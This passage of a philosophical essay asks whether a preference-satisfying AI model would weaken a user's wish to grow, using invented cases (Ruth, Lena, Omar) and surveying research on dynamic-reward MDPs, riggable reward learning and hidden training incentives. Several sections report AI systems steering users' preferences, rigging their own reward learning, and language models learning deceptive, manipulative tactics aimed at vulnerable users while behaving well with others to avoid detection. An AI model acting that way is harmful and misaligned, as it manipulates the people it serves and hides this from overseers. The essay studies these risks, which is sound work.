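Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that adaptive preferences can give people good reasons to act. On his view, as Breakey reports it, a preference counts if the person would endorse it after examining it, even if she did not acquire it autonomously. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. Now grown up and free of them, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing because of how she came to love it would do her real harm. Ruth's love of her evenings has a more innocent history. If she would endorse it on reflection, she has good reason to act on it by Bruckner's test.

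This test has the same problem as Christman's, since Ruth would be judging by the values that her comfort gave her. Breakey presumes that people will endorse an adaptation that makes them happier unless they have some commitment that counts against it, and notes that Bruckner considers ambitions as commitments of this kind. Ruth's wish to grow was such a commitment, but she no longer has it. Pettigrew describes how adaptation can spread from a person's desires to her desires about those desires, and on to higher levels, until every level agrees.

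Breakey also draws a defence of adaptation from the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that one is unlikely to fulfil or can fulfil only with great sacrifice. Giving them up makes people happier, and for the Stoics it also made them freer, because nobody can control you by granting or withholding what you don't want. Ruth gains less from adapting. She could have fulfilled her wish to play by practising some dull scales, and the assistant can grant or withhold what she has come to want instead.

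Elizabeth Barnes worries that talk of adaptive preferences gives outsiders an excuse not to listen to the many disabled people who say they are flourishing. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* sets out her objection to Nussbaum's approach, which she argues implies that physically disabled people lack some basic good. Theorists can then dismiss these people's preference for the lives they have as a way of coping. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) defends the view that disability is in no way sub-optimal, although it may be a harm in a restricted sense. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes her reminder that in the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

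Anyone who tells the contented Ruth that she only thinks she is happy may be making the same mistake. People who write about human development probably take it as common sense that lives of striving are better. But taking people at their word doesn't settle which Ruth to believe. Barnes's disabled witnesses are contradicting outsiders, whereas the contented Ruth is contradicting her earlier self, who knew both practice and ease and did not want to stop caring about learning.

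One can also discount a preference without insulting the person who has it. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to someone's well-being from those that are a bad guide only to what a just society owes her. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a malnourished widow who puts her children's food first may be rational. Her contentment is still no reason to give her less healthcare. Similarly, one could accept that Ruth is rational and happy and still deny that her contentment cancels whatever the assistant owed her.

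Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* is about development work with women in poor countries. A review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition of adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that do not favour it, and that they might give up after scrutinising them and living in better conditions. Khader doesn't require these preferences to be irrational or unconscious, and she objects to treating the people who have them as lacking autonomy. She warns that observers often misread people's choices. For example, a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex is protecting her income and physical safety, not showing indifference to her health. Observers also mistake unfamiliar ways of living well for deprivation.

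These warnings are useful in Ruth's case. Someone who sees her order dinner every night may mistake exhaustion after work for a lack of interest in learning, or may not notice that she is growing in ways unrelated to the cello. By Khader's definition, her contentment is almost certainly not adaptive, because a comfortable life is consistent with basic flourishing. That leaves open whether she is worse off in some fuller sense. The reviewer, though, accuses Khader of inferring what these preferences are from premises about how to treat people decently. It would be rude to tell Ruth that her contentment isn't really her own, but the rudeness isn't evidence that the contentment is her own.

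### Omar, Ruth and Lena

Ruth's neighbour Omar spent two years wondering whether to go on improving himself. He argued about it with friends, tried some months of hard study and some of idleness, and concluded that he had been striving out of vanity. Then he told his assistant to stop suggesting courses. Elster calls this character planning. Omar can explain his choice without undermining it, so it isn't covert in Colburn's sense, and he endorses the result. His wish to grow has gone, and the idea of adaptive preferences gives nobody a reason to bring it back. The only doubt is that if he began reflecting after ten very comfortable years, comfort may already have shaped the standards he applied. Elster later thought he had been too enthusiastic about people's ability to choose their own characters.

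Ruth's striving faded without her noticing, which makes her contentment adaptive in the wide sense but not in Elster's. Whether it passes Colburn's test depends on how she explains it to herself. If she says she was never really musical, and believes this only because it spares her from practising scales, the influence is covert and she is close to the fox. But she might say that she got used to being comfortable and likes it, which would be true, and she would keep the preference knowing this. Her contentment would then pass Colburn's test, and this is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to defend the reply by dismissing it as adaptive.

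Lena, Ruth's daughter, has had an assistant to do things for her since she was born, and she has never wanted to be more capable than she is. Unlike the fox, she had no earlier desire to lose, so only an account as broad as Sen's applies to her. The objection's second premise doesn't quite describe her either, because comfort kept her wish to grow from forming rather than weakening it. The assistant therefore has no record of her ever feeling differently.

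One could give Lena a year of lessons and see whether, like the women of Andhra Pradesh, she would refuse to go back. But the lessons would shape her wants just as ease has. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* quotes Nussbaum making a similar point about videos that encouraged poor Indian women to learn new skills. Nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught the women to hide in the house all day, so people who approve of the change must already value economic independence and self-respect. Whoever arranges Lena's lessons has likewise already decided that growth is good, and the reply from higher-order desires was meant to avoid deciding that in advance.

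Breakey argues that a person's adaptive preferences give her good reasons to accept or refuse what happens to her, but are a poor basis for deciding which opportunities other people should have. Ruth is content, but even if she did well to stop caring about the cello, it doesn't follow that her daughter Lena would do well never to start.

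## How a system can change the wants it serves

Ruth's wish to grow may have faded because her assistant steered her away from it, or because the assistant brought dinner whenever she asked. The objection's third premise covers both cases. Computer scientists have modelled both mathematically. The models help to show what a system would have to be like to change its users' wants, but they can't predict what a particular product will do to a particular person.

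### A model in which the scorer can change

Researchers usually describe a system that makes decisions over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set S of situations, a set A of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of H steps. For an assistant planning Ruth's next three hundred evenings, H is 300.

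An ordinary MDP uses the same reward function to score outcomes whatever the assistant does to Ruth. Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction in what they call a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, is everything in a person that determines how she currently evaluates outcomes, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so Ruth can score the same evening of practising scales differently when she is tired than when she is eager. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change Ruth's cognitive state, and therefore her reward function, as well as her surroundings.

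If the possible scorers disagree so much that no policy is best for all of them, somebody has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. The most familiar, "real-time reward", scores each step by the person as she is at that step and adds up the results:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1.

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. Carroll and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of treating θ as one more feature of the situation and keeping a single reward function. They argue that this either adopts real-time reward without defending it or leaves open how to count scorers who disagree.

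### Bob and the conspiracy theories

We can say that a system has influenced someone only if we know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, as the baseline, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under π_noop. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every optimal policy influences her.

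In the main example, an AI system either shows a man named Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. The scores he gives depend on whether he is a conspiracy theorist or his usual self at the time.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
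| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, a system that always does nothing earns 10 points per step. One that always shows conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step, while the usual Bob is still scoring, and 100 on every later step. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 points to 0), but showing conspiracy theories earns more over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). So over three or more steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although the usual Bob would never want to see such material, even if he became one.

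One could object that −100 is too small. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should reflect all the time he would spend as one, and so grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new way of life, and the two could keep raising their scores forever. Ruth has the same difficulty in scoring her wish to remain someone who cares about learning, because whether she gives it 400 points or 4,000, a later Ruth will also be assigning scores.

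The states, actions and scores in Bob's example also fit another one, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she won't feel like it. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, an assistant that coached a reluctant Ruth and one that talked her out of the cello could have the same formal description. The model can detect influence, but someone still has to judge whether that influence is growth.

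### When changing the person pays

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a general condition under which influence pays. It covers a person with two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after an irreversible change that only one particular action can bring about. There are finitely many situations, and chance plays no part. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time score per step if the system follows policy π for ever, starting in situation s with the person in state θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

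r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where s₀ is the situation at the start, s₁ is the one just after the change, and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that leaves the person as she was. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

If the system can please the changed person more on average than it could ever please the original one, a long enough plan will include changing her. Changing her may involve a loss, but that loss occurs only once, while the gain of at least ε per step accumulates.

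Ruth's invented scores can illustrate this. Suppose that a run of comfortable evenings would change her for good and that only practice would keep her as she is. A comfortable evening scores 3 points and an evening of practice scores 1, with a further 900 at the end for practice. Over three hundred evenings, practice leads by 1,200 to 900. Over five hundred, comfort leads by 1,500 to 1,400, and its lead grows by 2 points with every further evening. On these figures, the assistant gives up on Ruth's wish because it looks further ahead, though a defender of the reply might have hoped that a far-sighted assistant would protect it.

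The result depends on which version of Ruth is easier to please. If she became good enough for an evening with the cello to score 4, comfort could never catch up, and a long horizon would favour coaching. If she had started out contented and incurious, the assistant could even have an incentive, under the same theorem, to make her a musician. Theorem 1 leads to the third premise only if people who want easy things are generally easier to satisfy, which is a plausible claim about people but not part of the theorem.

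Real-time reward also assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. In her original state, a person gives inaction 5 points and being influenced by the system 0. In her influenced state, she scores everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer the system to leave her alone. Yet over ten steps, always leaving her alone scores 50 in total, while influencing her until the last step scores 185. An assistant could do the same to Ruth by putting her in a mood to give high marks, though she would not want this in either mood.

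### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Influence is sometimes worthwhile to a system only over a long horizon, so building systems that plan only a step or two ahead prevents some of it. A system can't learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion if its training covers only five steps, and converting Bob isn't worthwhile over two. But a short horizon also leaves out the later drawbacks of influence, which may be the only reason influence isn't worthwhile.

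Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a better response from a trusting reader than honest news does, but it leaves her disillusioned with the service and lowers her later scores. A system that plans one step ahead picks the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the disillusionment and picks the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to raise its scores by making users addicted, a strategy that a system planning a single step could not have learned.

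No planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues constructed an example in which influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender may pick videos one at a time, apparently without any plan, but choose each because it predicts that video will lead to the longest viewing session. If its engineers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the policy that a long-term planner would have chosen.

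Limiting the assistant to considering one evening at a time doesn't help Ruth. Each evening it gives comfort 3 points and practice 1, so it orders dinner. After three hundred evenings, it has acted just as it would have under a long-term plan to change her, though it had no such plan.

### Learning what Ruth wants

So far the assistant has known how every version of Ruth would score an evening. A real assistant has to learn this while acting on what it has already learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study such systems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A learning process, in their sense, gives each candidate reward function a probability based on what the system has done and observed.

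Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so if the answer is "banker" the child will earn 10 points, and if it is "doctor" only 1. What the child is really doing depends on how the parents would answer:

- If the parents are bound to agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.
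- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't make "banker" more probable by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable, because no policy shifts the expected result. But it isn't uninfluenceable, since when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent settles the career.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child who knows this picks a career by picking a parent, and learns nothing.

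Riggable learning can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. If banking is the right career, the child gets 9 points for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father. If medicine is right, it gets 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by a point under both reward functions. But a child who asks the mother will score itself as a banker and get 9, while a child who asks the father will score itself as a doctor and get 1. A child that maximises its score therefore asks the mother, and ends up a point worse off under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this behaviour under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

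Unriggable learning has problems of its own. Imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if its side loses. The swap leaves each reward function with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

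In experiments on a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues also found learners that avoided asking. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent had this information, but its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor until it asked. So it never asked, and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 points by its own reward function but −0.1 by the correct one. An assistant built this way might avoid mentioning the cello to Ruth, since a clear answer could commit it to months of coaching for fewer points.

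### Is there a fact about what she really wants?

Uninfluenceable learning would prevent all this, but it requires that what Ruth really wants be a fact the assistant can discover and can't alter. Some facts about her wants qualify, such as whether she wanted, on the first evening, to go on caring about learning, which nobody can change now. But what she will want in five years may depend on whether she spends them on coaching or on dinners. Even if it is already a fact what she would want in each case, the assistant determines which answer she will give by choosing between coaching and dinners, just as it could determine the answer it gets by choosing which of two disagreeing parents to ask.

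Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true reward function lies beneath Ruth's changing wants, and doubt that anyone could recover it if it did. One would have to either correct her answers for all her biases, which nobody has an adequate model of, or question her in an ideal state of calm and full information that no human being can reach. No method could find a love of the cello suites that Ruth has yet to acquire by practising, since the assistant's coaching would help to create it.

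Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a system is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if its goal is instead to maximise the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched it on. Ruth's assistant could likewise aim at what she would have come to want without it. The assistant may be unable to change that target, but the target could be wrong. Perhaps Ruth would have given up the cello by Christmas on her own, and wanted an assistant because she knew this.

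Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ruth would presumably insist on being able to tell her assistant that she has changed her mind. An assistant that lets her do so could, in principle, push its own learning in a convenient direction.

### Steering learned in training

A system may steer people even if no one programmed it to plan ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn that behaviour, and revealed if it would. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A recommender can therefore be harmless for years until engineers reveal a hidden incentive by changing how they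 train it, even if they keep the same performance measure.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. An agent that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agents to count only the current round, which should lead them to defect, and under ordinary training almost all of them did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated. Each learner still counted only the current round, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

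Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news service. Recommenders that went through the same selection became accurate sooner and changed their users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The simulation was written so that people grew more interested in whatever they saw, so the result is not evidence about real readers. It does show that training can produce recommenders that exploit such a tendency where it exists.

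Language models can also learn to manipulate users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the behaviour hard to detect. However, manipulating someone into giving a thumbs up doesn't necessarily change what they want in the long run.

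Developers often train assistants against a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour, rather than on raw feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests one such model with 360 artificial prompts written to draw out disempowering answers. For each prompt, the researchers generated several answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one the preference model rated highest. The preference model showed no strong preference for answers that could disempower the user, but it sometimes rated one above another that could not, perhaps because people like disempowering answers in the short term. So this training may push assistants in the direction the objection describes, but apparently much less than training on users' raw feedback would.

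### Drift without an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (2021) offers a precise test for one kind of incentive to steer people. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a chain of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks can have one over its users' opinions, because its choice of articles affects their opinions and their opinions affect what they click on. If it is instead rewarded for predicted clicks that don't depend on any change in opinion, the chain no longer runs through their opinions. The recommender is still rewarded for delivering articles people like, but changing their minds doesn't increase its reward.

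*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach to systems that act over many steps. In its example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues train their agent to value each route as if its actions could not move the person, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

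This agent won't use people as a means to its end, but it has no reason to pull them out of the river either. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about preferences: a system can have no incentive to change someone's preferences and also no incentive to preserve them. They think it is often better for a system to have neither incentive, since nobody should want it to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

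Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. Interests moved faster when users saw the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, so the drift in that simulation came partly from serving people well.

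Their method makes a system safe only if the things it affects are "stable", by which they mean that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves. Attention may be less stable. *Constructive Alignment* describes a recommender that aims only at immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating material, which may leave people with shorter attention spans and less interest in anything long.

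Ruth's wish to grow could be unstable in the same way. Suppose the strength of her wish is a number from 0 to 1. Her assistant offers her something challenging when the number is 0.50 or more, and lets her rest when it is lower. Each challenging day raises the number by 0.02, and each comfortable day lowers it by 0.02. The numbers are invented, but the assistant's rule is a reasonable way to follow what she currently wants.

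She starts at 0.60. If nothing goes wrong, the assistant challenges her every day, and her wish reaches 1 after twenty days. But if she spends the first six days ill in bed, her wish drops to 0.48. When she recovers, the assistant observes that her wish is below 0.50 and lets her rest, so it keeps falling and reaches zero after 24 more days. If she had been ill for only five days, her wish would have fallen only to 0.50, the assistant would have brought out the cello, and her wish would have reached 1 after 25 more days.

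The trouble comes from a loop in which Ruth's wish and her actions determine each other, so a small accident can determine where she ends up. The assistant's rule doesn't reward it for weakening her wish. The assistant makes no forecasts, earns no points and deceives nobody, and it would follow the rule just as faithfully if comfort strengthened the wish.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence incentives broadly enough to cover cases like this. If the assistant aims to match Ruth's present wish each day, every optimal policy may change how she develops, and they would call that an influence incentive even though the change is a side effect. *Agent Incentives* would find no incentive here, because the assistant's success at matching today's wish doesn't depend on changing tomorrow's. The broad definition also needs a baseline. The assistant changed Ruth's development if she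 would otherwise have picked up the cello out of boredom once she was well, but not if she would have stayed on the sofa anyway, although even then it let the wish go. Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who would probably have asked Ruth after she recovered whether she was ready to start again.

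### What the third premise needs

Serving people would change their wish to grow if the assistant deliberately steered them, but only some systems would do this. The assistant would have to plan far enough ahead, count the scores people give after it has changed them, and find them easier to please once changed. Steering learned in training doesn't require the assistant to plan, but it requires a training method that favours assistants whose users have changed. In principle, developers could avoid both kinds of steering by changing the objective or the training.

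The premise needs neither, because it holds only that a preference-satisfying AI would cause the weakening or let it happen, even as a side effect. That happens if the assistant goes by what Ruth wants at the time and has no separate reason to keep her wish alive. This is a very natural way to build an assistant, but not every preference-satisfying AI works this way. One that still gave weight to what Ruth wanted before she fell ill would have coached her on the seventh day.

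If the argument relies on side effects, its third premise is easier to defend, but it depends more on the claim that comfort weakens the wish to grow. If a comfortable day didn't weaken Ruth's wish, the wish would be at 0.60 when she recovered from her illness, and she would go back to work. A system with an incentive to steer depends less on comfort, because it could learn to use flattery or discouragement if dinners didn't weaken her wish.

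## Which version of the person should the system serve?

If Ruth's assistant had brought out the cello on the seventh day, it would have been acting for Ruth as she was before she fell ill, although by then she wanted to rest. Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve. They find that each one either risks changing people in ways that look wrong or is so cautious that the system can do very little.

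### Two versions of Ruth

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Each evening the assistant can coach Ruth, do nothing, or make her comfortable. In cognitive state A she wants to grow, and in state C she is content as she is. Her state determines how she scores the evening:

| | Coaching | Nothing | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager Ruth (state A) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Contented Ruth (state C) | 1 | 7 | 10 |

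A comfortable evening puts her in state C, an evening of coaching puts her in state A, and she stays as she was if the assistant does nothing. The earlier sums added points at the end for being able to play and for still caring about learning. Here, her wish to grow affects each evening's score instead.

Eager Ruth would like coaching every evening and contented Ruth would like comfort every evening, regardless of whether she turned out to be eager or contented that evening. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy has the highest expected total under R_θ for every cognitive state θ the person could reach. A difference in scores is not enough to make a situation ambiguous. If contented Ruth gave coaching 11 points, the two would still disagree about how good most evenings were, but both would rank constant coaching first, so nobody would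 have to choose between them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI should follow a person's latest preferences, earlier ones, or some combination when their moral judgements shift over time. Carroll and colleagues' list of options also includes versions of the person who might never exist.

### Eight objectives

In the formulas below, R_θ(t) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. The sums run over the H steps of the plan. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. P_π gives probabilities when the system follows policy π, and P_noop gives them when it does nothing. EU_θ(π) is the expected total score under policy π if a person in state θ scores every step.

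| Objective | What the system aims for | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest Σ R_θₜ(t) | The person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it | Changing her into someone easier to please can pay |
| Final reward | Highest Σ R_θ_H(t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any change pays if she ends up pleased enough |
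| Initial reward | Highest Σ R_θ₀(t) | If later scores don't count, there seems to be nothing to gain by changing them | It can hold her to old evaluations, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
| Natural-shifts reward | Highest Σₜ Σ_θ P_noop(θₜ = θ) R_θ(t) | It follows the changes she would have gone through without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and the system may still change her |
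| Constrained real-time reward | Highest Σ R_θₜ(t) among policies with P_π(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁) = P_noop(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁) | It rules out influence altogether | It also rules out helpful influence, and may leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Highest R_θₜ(t) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change her | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
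| Privileged reward | Highest Σ R_θ⋆(t) for one chosen state θ⋆ | If one set of evaluations is correct, the system should use it | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | A policy with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, such that no other policy does better for one θ and no worse for the rest | No version of her does worse than she would without the system | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

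Some of these resemble what developers already do, although the match depends on simplifying assumptions. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so a persuasive answer can change the rater before she rates it. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken training on such ratings to final reward. Learning someone's preferences once and then training a system on that record is closer to initial reward. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in which θ⋆ is an idealised state that no actual person could reach.

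### Five evenings

Suppose Ruth starts out eager and the assistant plans for five evenings. Under real-time reward, coaching her every evening keeps her eager and earns 5 × 5 = 25. Making her comfortable every evening earns 2 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 42, because eager Ruth scores the first evening and contented Ruth scores the other four. So the best plan is to make her comfortable every evening.

Under final reward, Ruth as she is at the end scores all five evenings. Constant comfort leaves her contented and earns 5 × 10 = 50, while constant coaching leaves her eager and earns 25. Comfort would win even over a single evening, by 10 to 5, because the evening changes her before she scores it. Real-time reward at least counts her reluctance once, and over a single evening it favours coaching by 5 to 2.

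Initial reward uses eager Ruth's preferences to score every evening, including those she would live through as contented Ruth. Coaching earns 25 and comfort earns 5 × 2 = 10, so the assistant coaches her. This looks like the answer for anyone who hopes to defend the reply from higher-order desires.

Ruth's daughter Lena, who has always been content, makes it look less like one. Suppose Lena gives the same scores as her mother in each state but starts in state C. With initial reward, comfort earns 5 × 10 = 50 and coaching 5 × 1 = 5. The assistant therefore brings Lena her dinner, following the same rule that leads it to coach her mother.

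| Objective | Ruth, who starts eager | Lena, who starts contented |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Comfort, 42 to 25 | Comfort, 50 to 21 |
| Final | Comfort, 50 to 25 | Comfort, 50 to 25 |
| Initial | Coaching, 25 to 10 | Comfort, 50 to 5 |
| Natural-shifts | Coaching, 25 to 10 | Comfort, 50 to 5 |
| Constrained real-time | Coaching, 25 to 20 for doing nothing | Comfort, 50 to 35 for doing nothing |
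| Myopic | Coaching, 5 to 2 each evening | Comfort, 10 to 1 each evening |
| Privileged, using state A | Coaching, 25 to 10 | Coaching, 25 to 10 |
| Privileged, using state C | Comfort, 50 to 5 | Comfort, 50 to 5 |
| ParetoUD | Nothing | Nothing |

The assistant coaches Lena only under privileged reward with state A, and choosing that objective requires somebody to decide that eager people judge better than contented ones. More information may not settle who judges better, since Ruth knows what practice and dinners are like whichever state she is in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could work out what people would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. But they add that this leaves open what to do when someone's informed preferences change, whether through drift, choice or transformation.

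In this example, Ruth stays as she is if the assistant does nothing. This makes natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward look good, because both depend on how she would have changed without the assistant. Suppose instead that she would become contented after the second evening if the assistant did nothing. Natural-shifts reward then uses eager Ruth's scores for the first two evenings and contented Ruth's for the last three, so the assistant does best by coaching her twice and then bringing three dinners, for 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40. Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant is not even allowed to keep her eager, because she would have changed without it. A rule against influencing people can therefore stop a system from helping someone keep a wish she would otherwise lose.

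### Held to an earlier self

Initial reward can lead to lock-in, which means holding a person to one set of evaluations so that she can't revise them or revising them makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues take the term from discussions of how advanced AI might fix a whole society's values in place, and apply it to one person and one system. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man named Charlie wants while he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. If it is trained to satisfy those wants over many conversations, it will probably keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

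Lena could have the same trouble. Suppose a friend takes her to a concert on the third evening and she comes home eager to learn. An assistant using initial reward still uses contented Lena's scores, under which another dinner is worth 10 and a lesson 1. So it brings dinner, and by the next evening she is contented again. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeating the survey might not help, because a person who is already locked in may say she wants to stay as she is.

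Ashton and Franklin warn of a similar trap in recommender systems. If a system ignores what someone wants her future preferences to be, it may leave her stuck with preferences she doesn't want. That would happen to Lena if, after the concert, she wanted to stay eager.

Lock-in also makes initial reward an unreliable way to support growth, even in people who do start out eager. If Omar's assistant had learned his scores before he decided to stop striving, it would now coach him back into state A whenever it could. And if growing includes coming to want better things, Ruth's evaluations will eventually change as she grows. After a few years of lessons, she might want to give up the cello and write music. An assistant that still served her evaluations from the first evening would keep putting the cello in front of her.

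Carroll and colleagues give a comic version of this, set in a video game about running a kitchen. The more a player does a task, the more she enjoys it. She starts out caring only about the score and delivering finished dishes, and a robot acts on those initial preferences. Carrying onions would raise the score, but she might grow to like it and deliver fewer dishes, so the robot gets in her way whenever she tries to pick up an onion.

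The obvious repair is to have the assistant treat every evening as the first and plan for whoever Ruth is that evening. Omar would then be free to stop, and Lena could go on learning after the concert. But if the assistant once gave Ruth a comfortable evening by mistake, she would be contented the next day, and it would plan for contented Ruth from then on. The timing of the record matters too. If the assistant recorded Ruth's preferences when she was tired, it would probably find that she wanted dinner. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a system aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments.

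### The poet and the glass of water

A system that counts only a person's initial scores may still change those scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with a story adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

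Ambitious Derek's scores favour poetry, so under initial reward the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there. His evaluations then change, and he gives each step −10. The assistant had nothing to gain from changing his evaluations, but they changed when it gave him what he had wanted. The assistant also pushes him into poetry under myopic reward, and under natural-shifts reward because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone. With real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, it leaves him as he is.

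Carroll and colleagues label pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable, but allow that readers may disagree. One reason to disagree is that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance. Parfit's original passage is about himself and involves no machine. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and this desire was "not conditional on its own persistence": he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Ruth's wish to remain someone who cares about learning seems similarly unconditional, since it would be odd to want to keep caring only for as long as one happened to care. Using initial reward respects such a wish, because the wish still counts after the person has lost it. Whether a lost desire should still count is a question for philosophers of well-being, and the formulas assume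 an answer.

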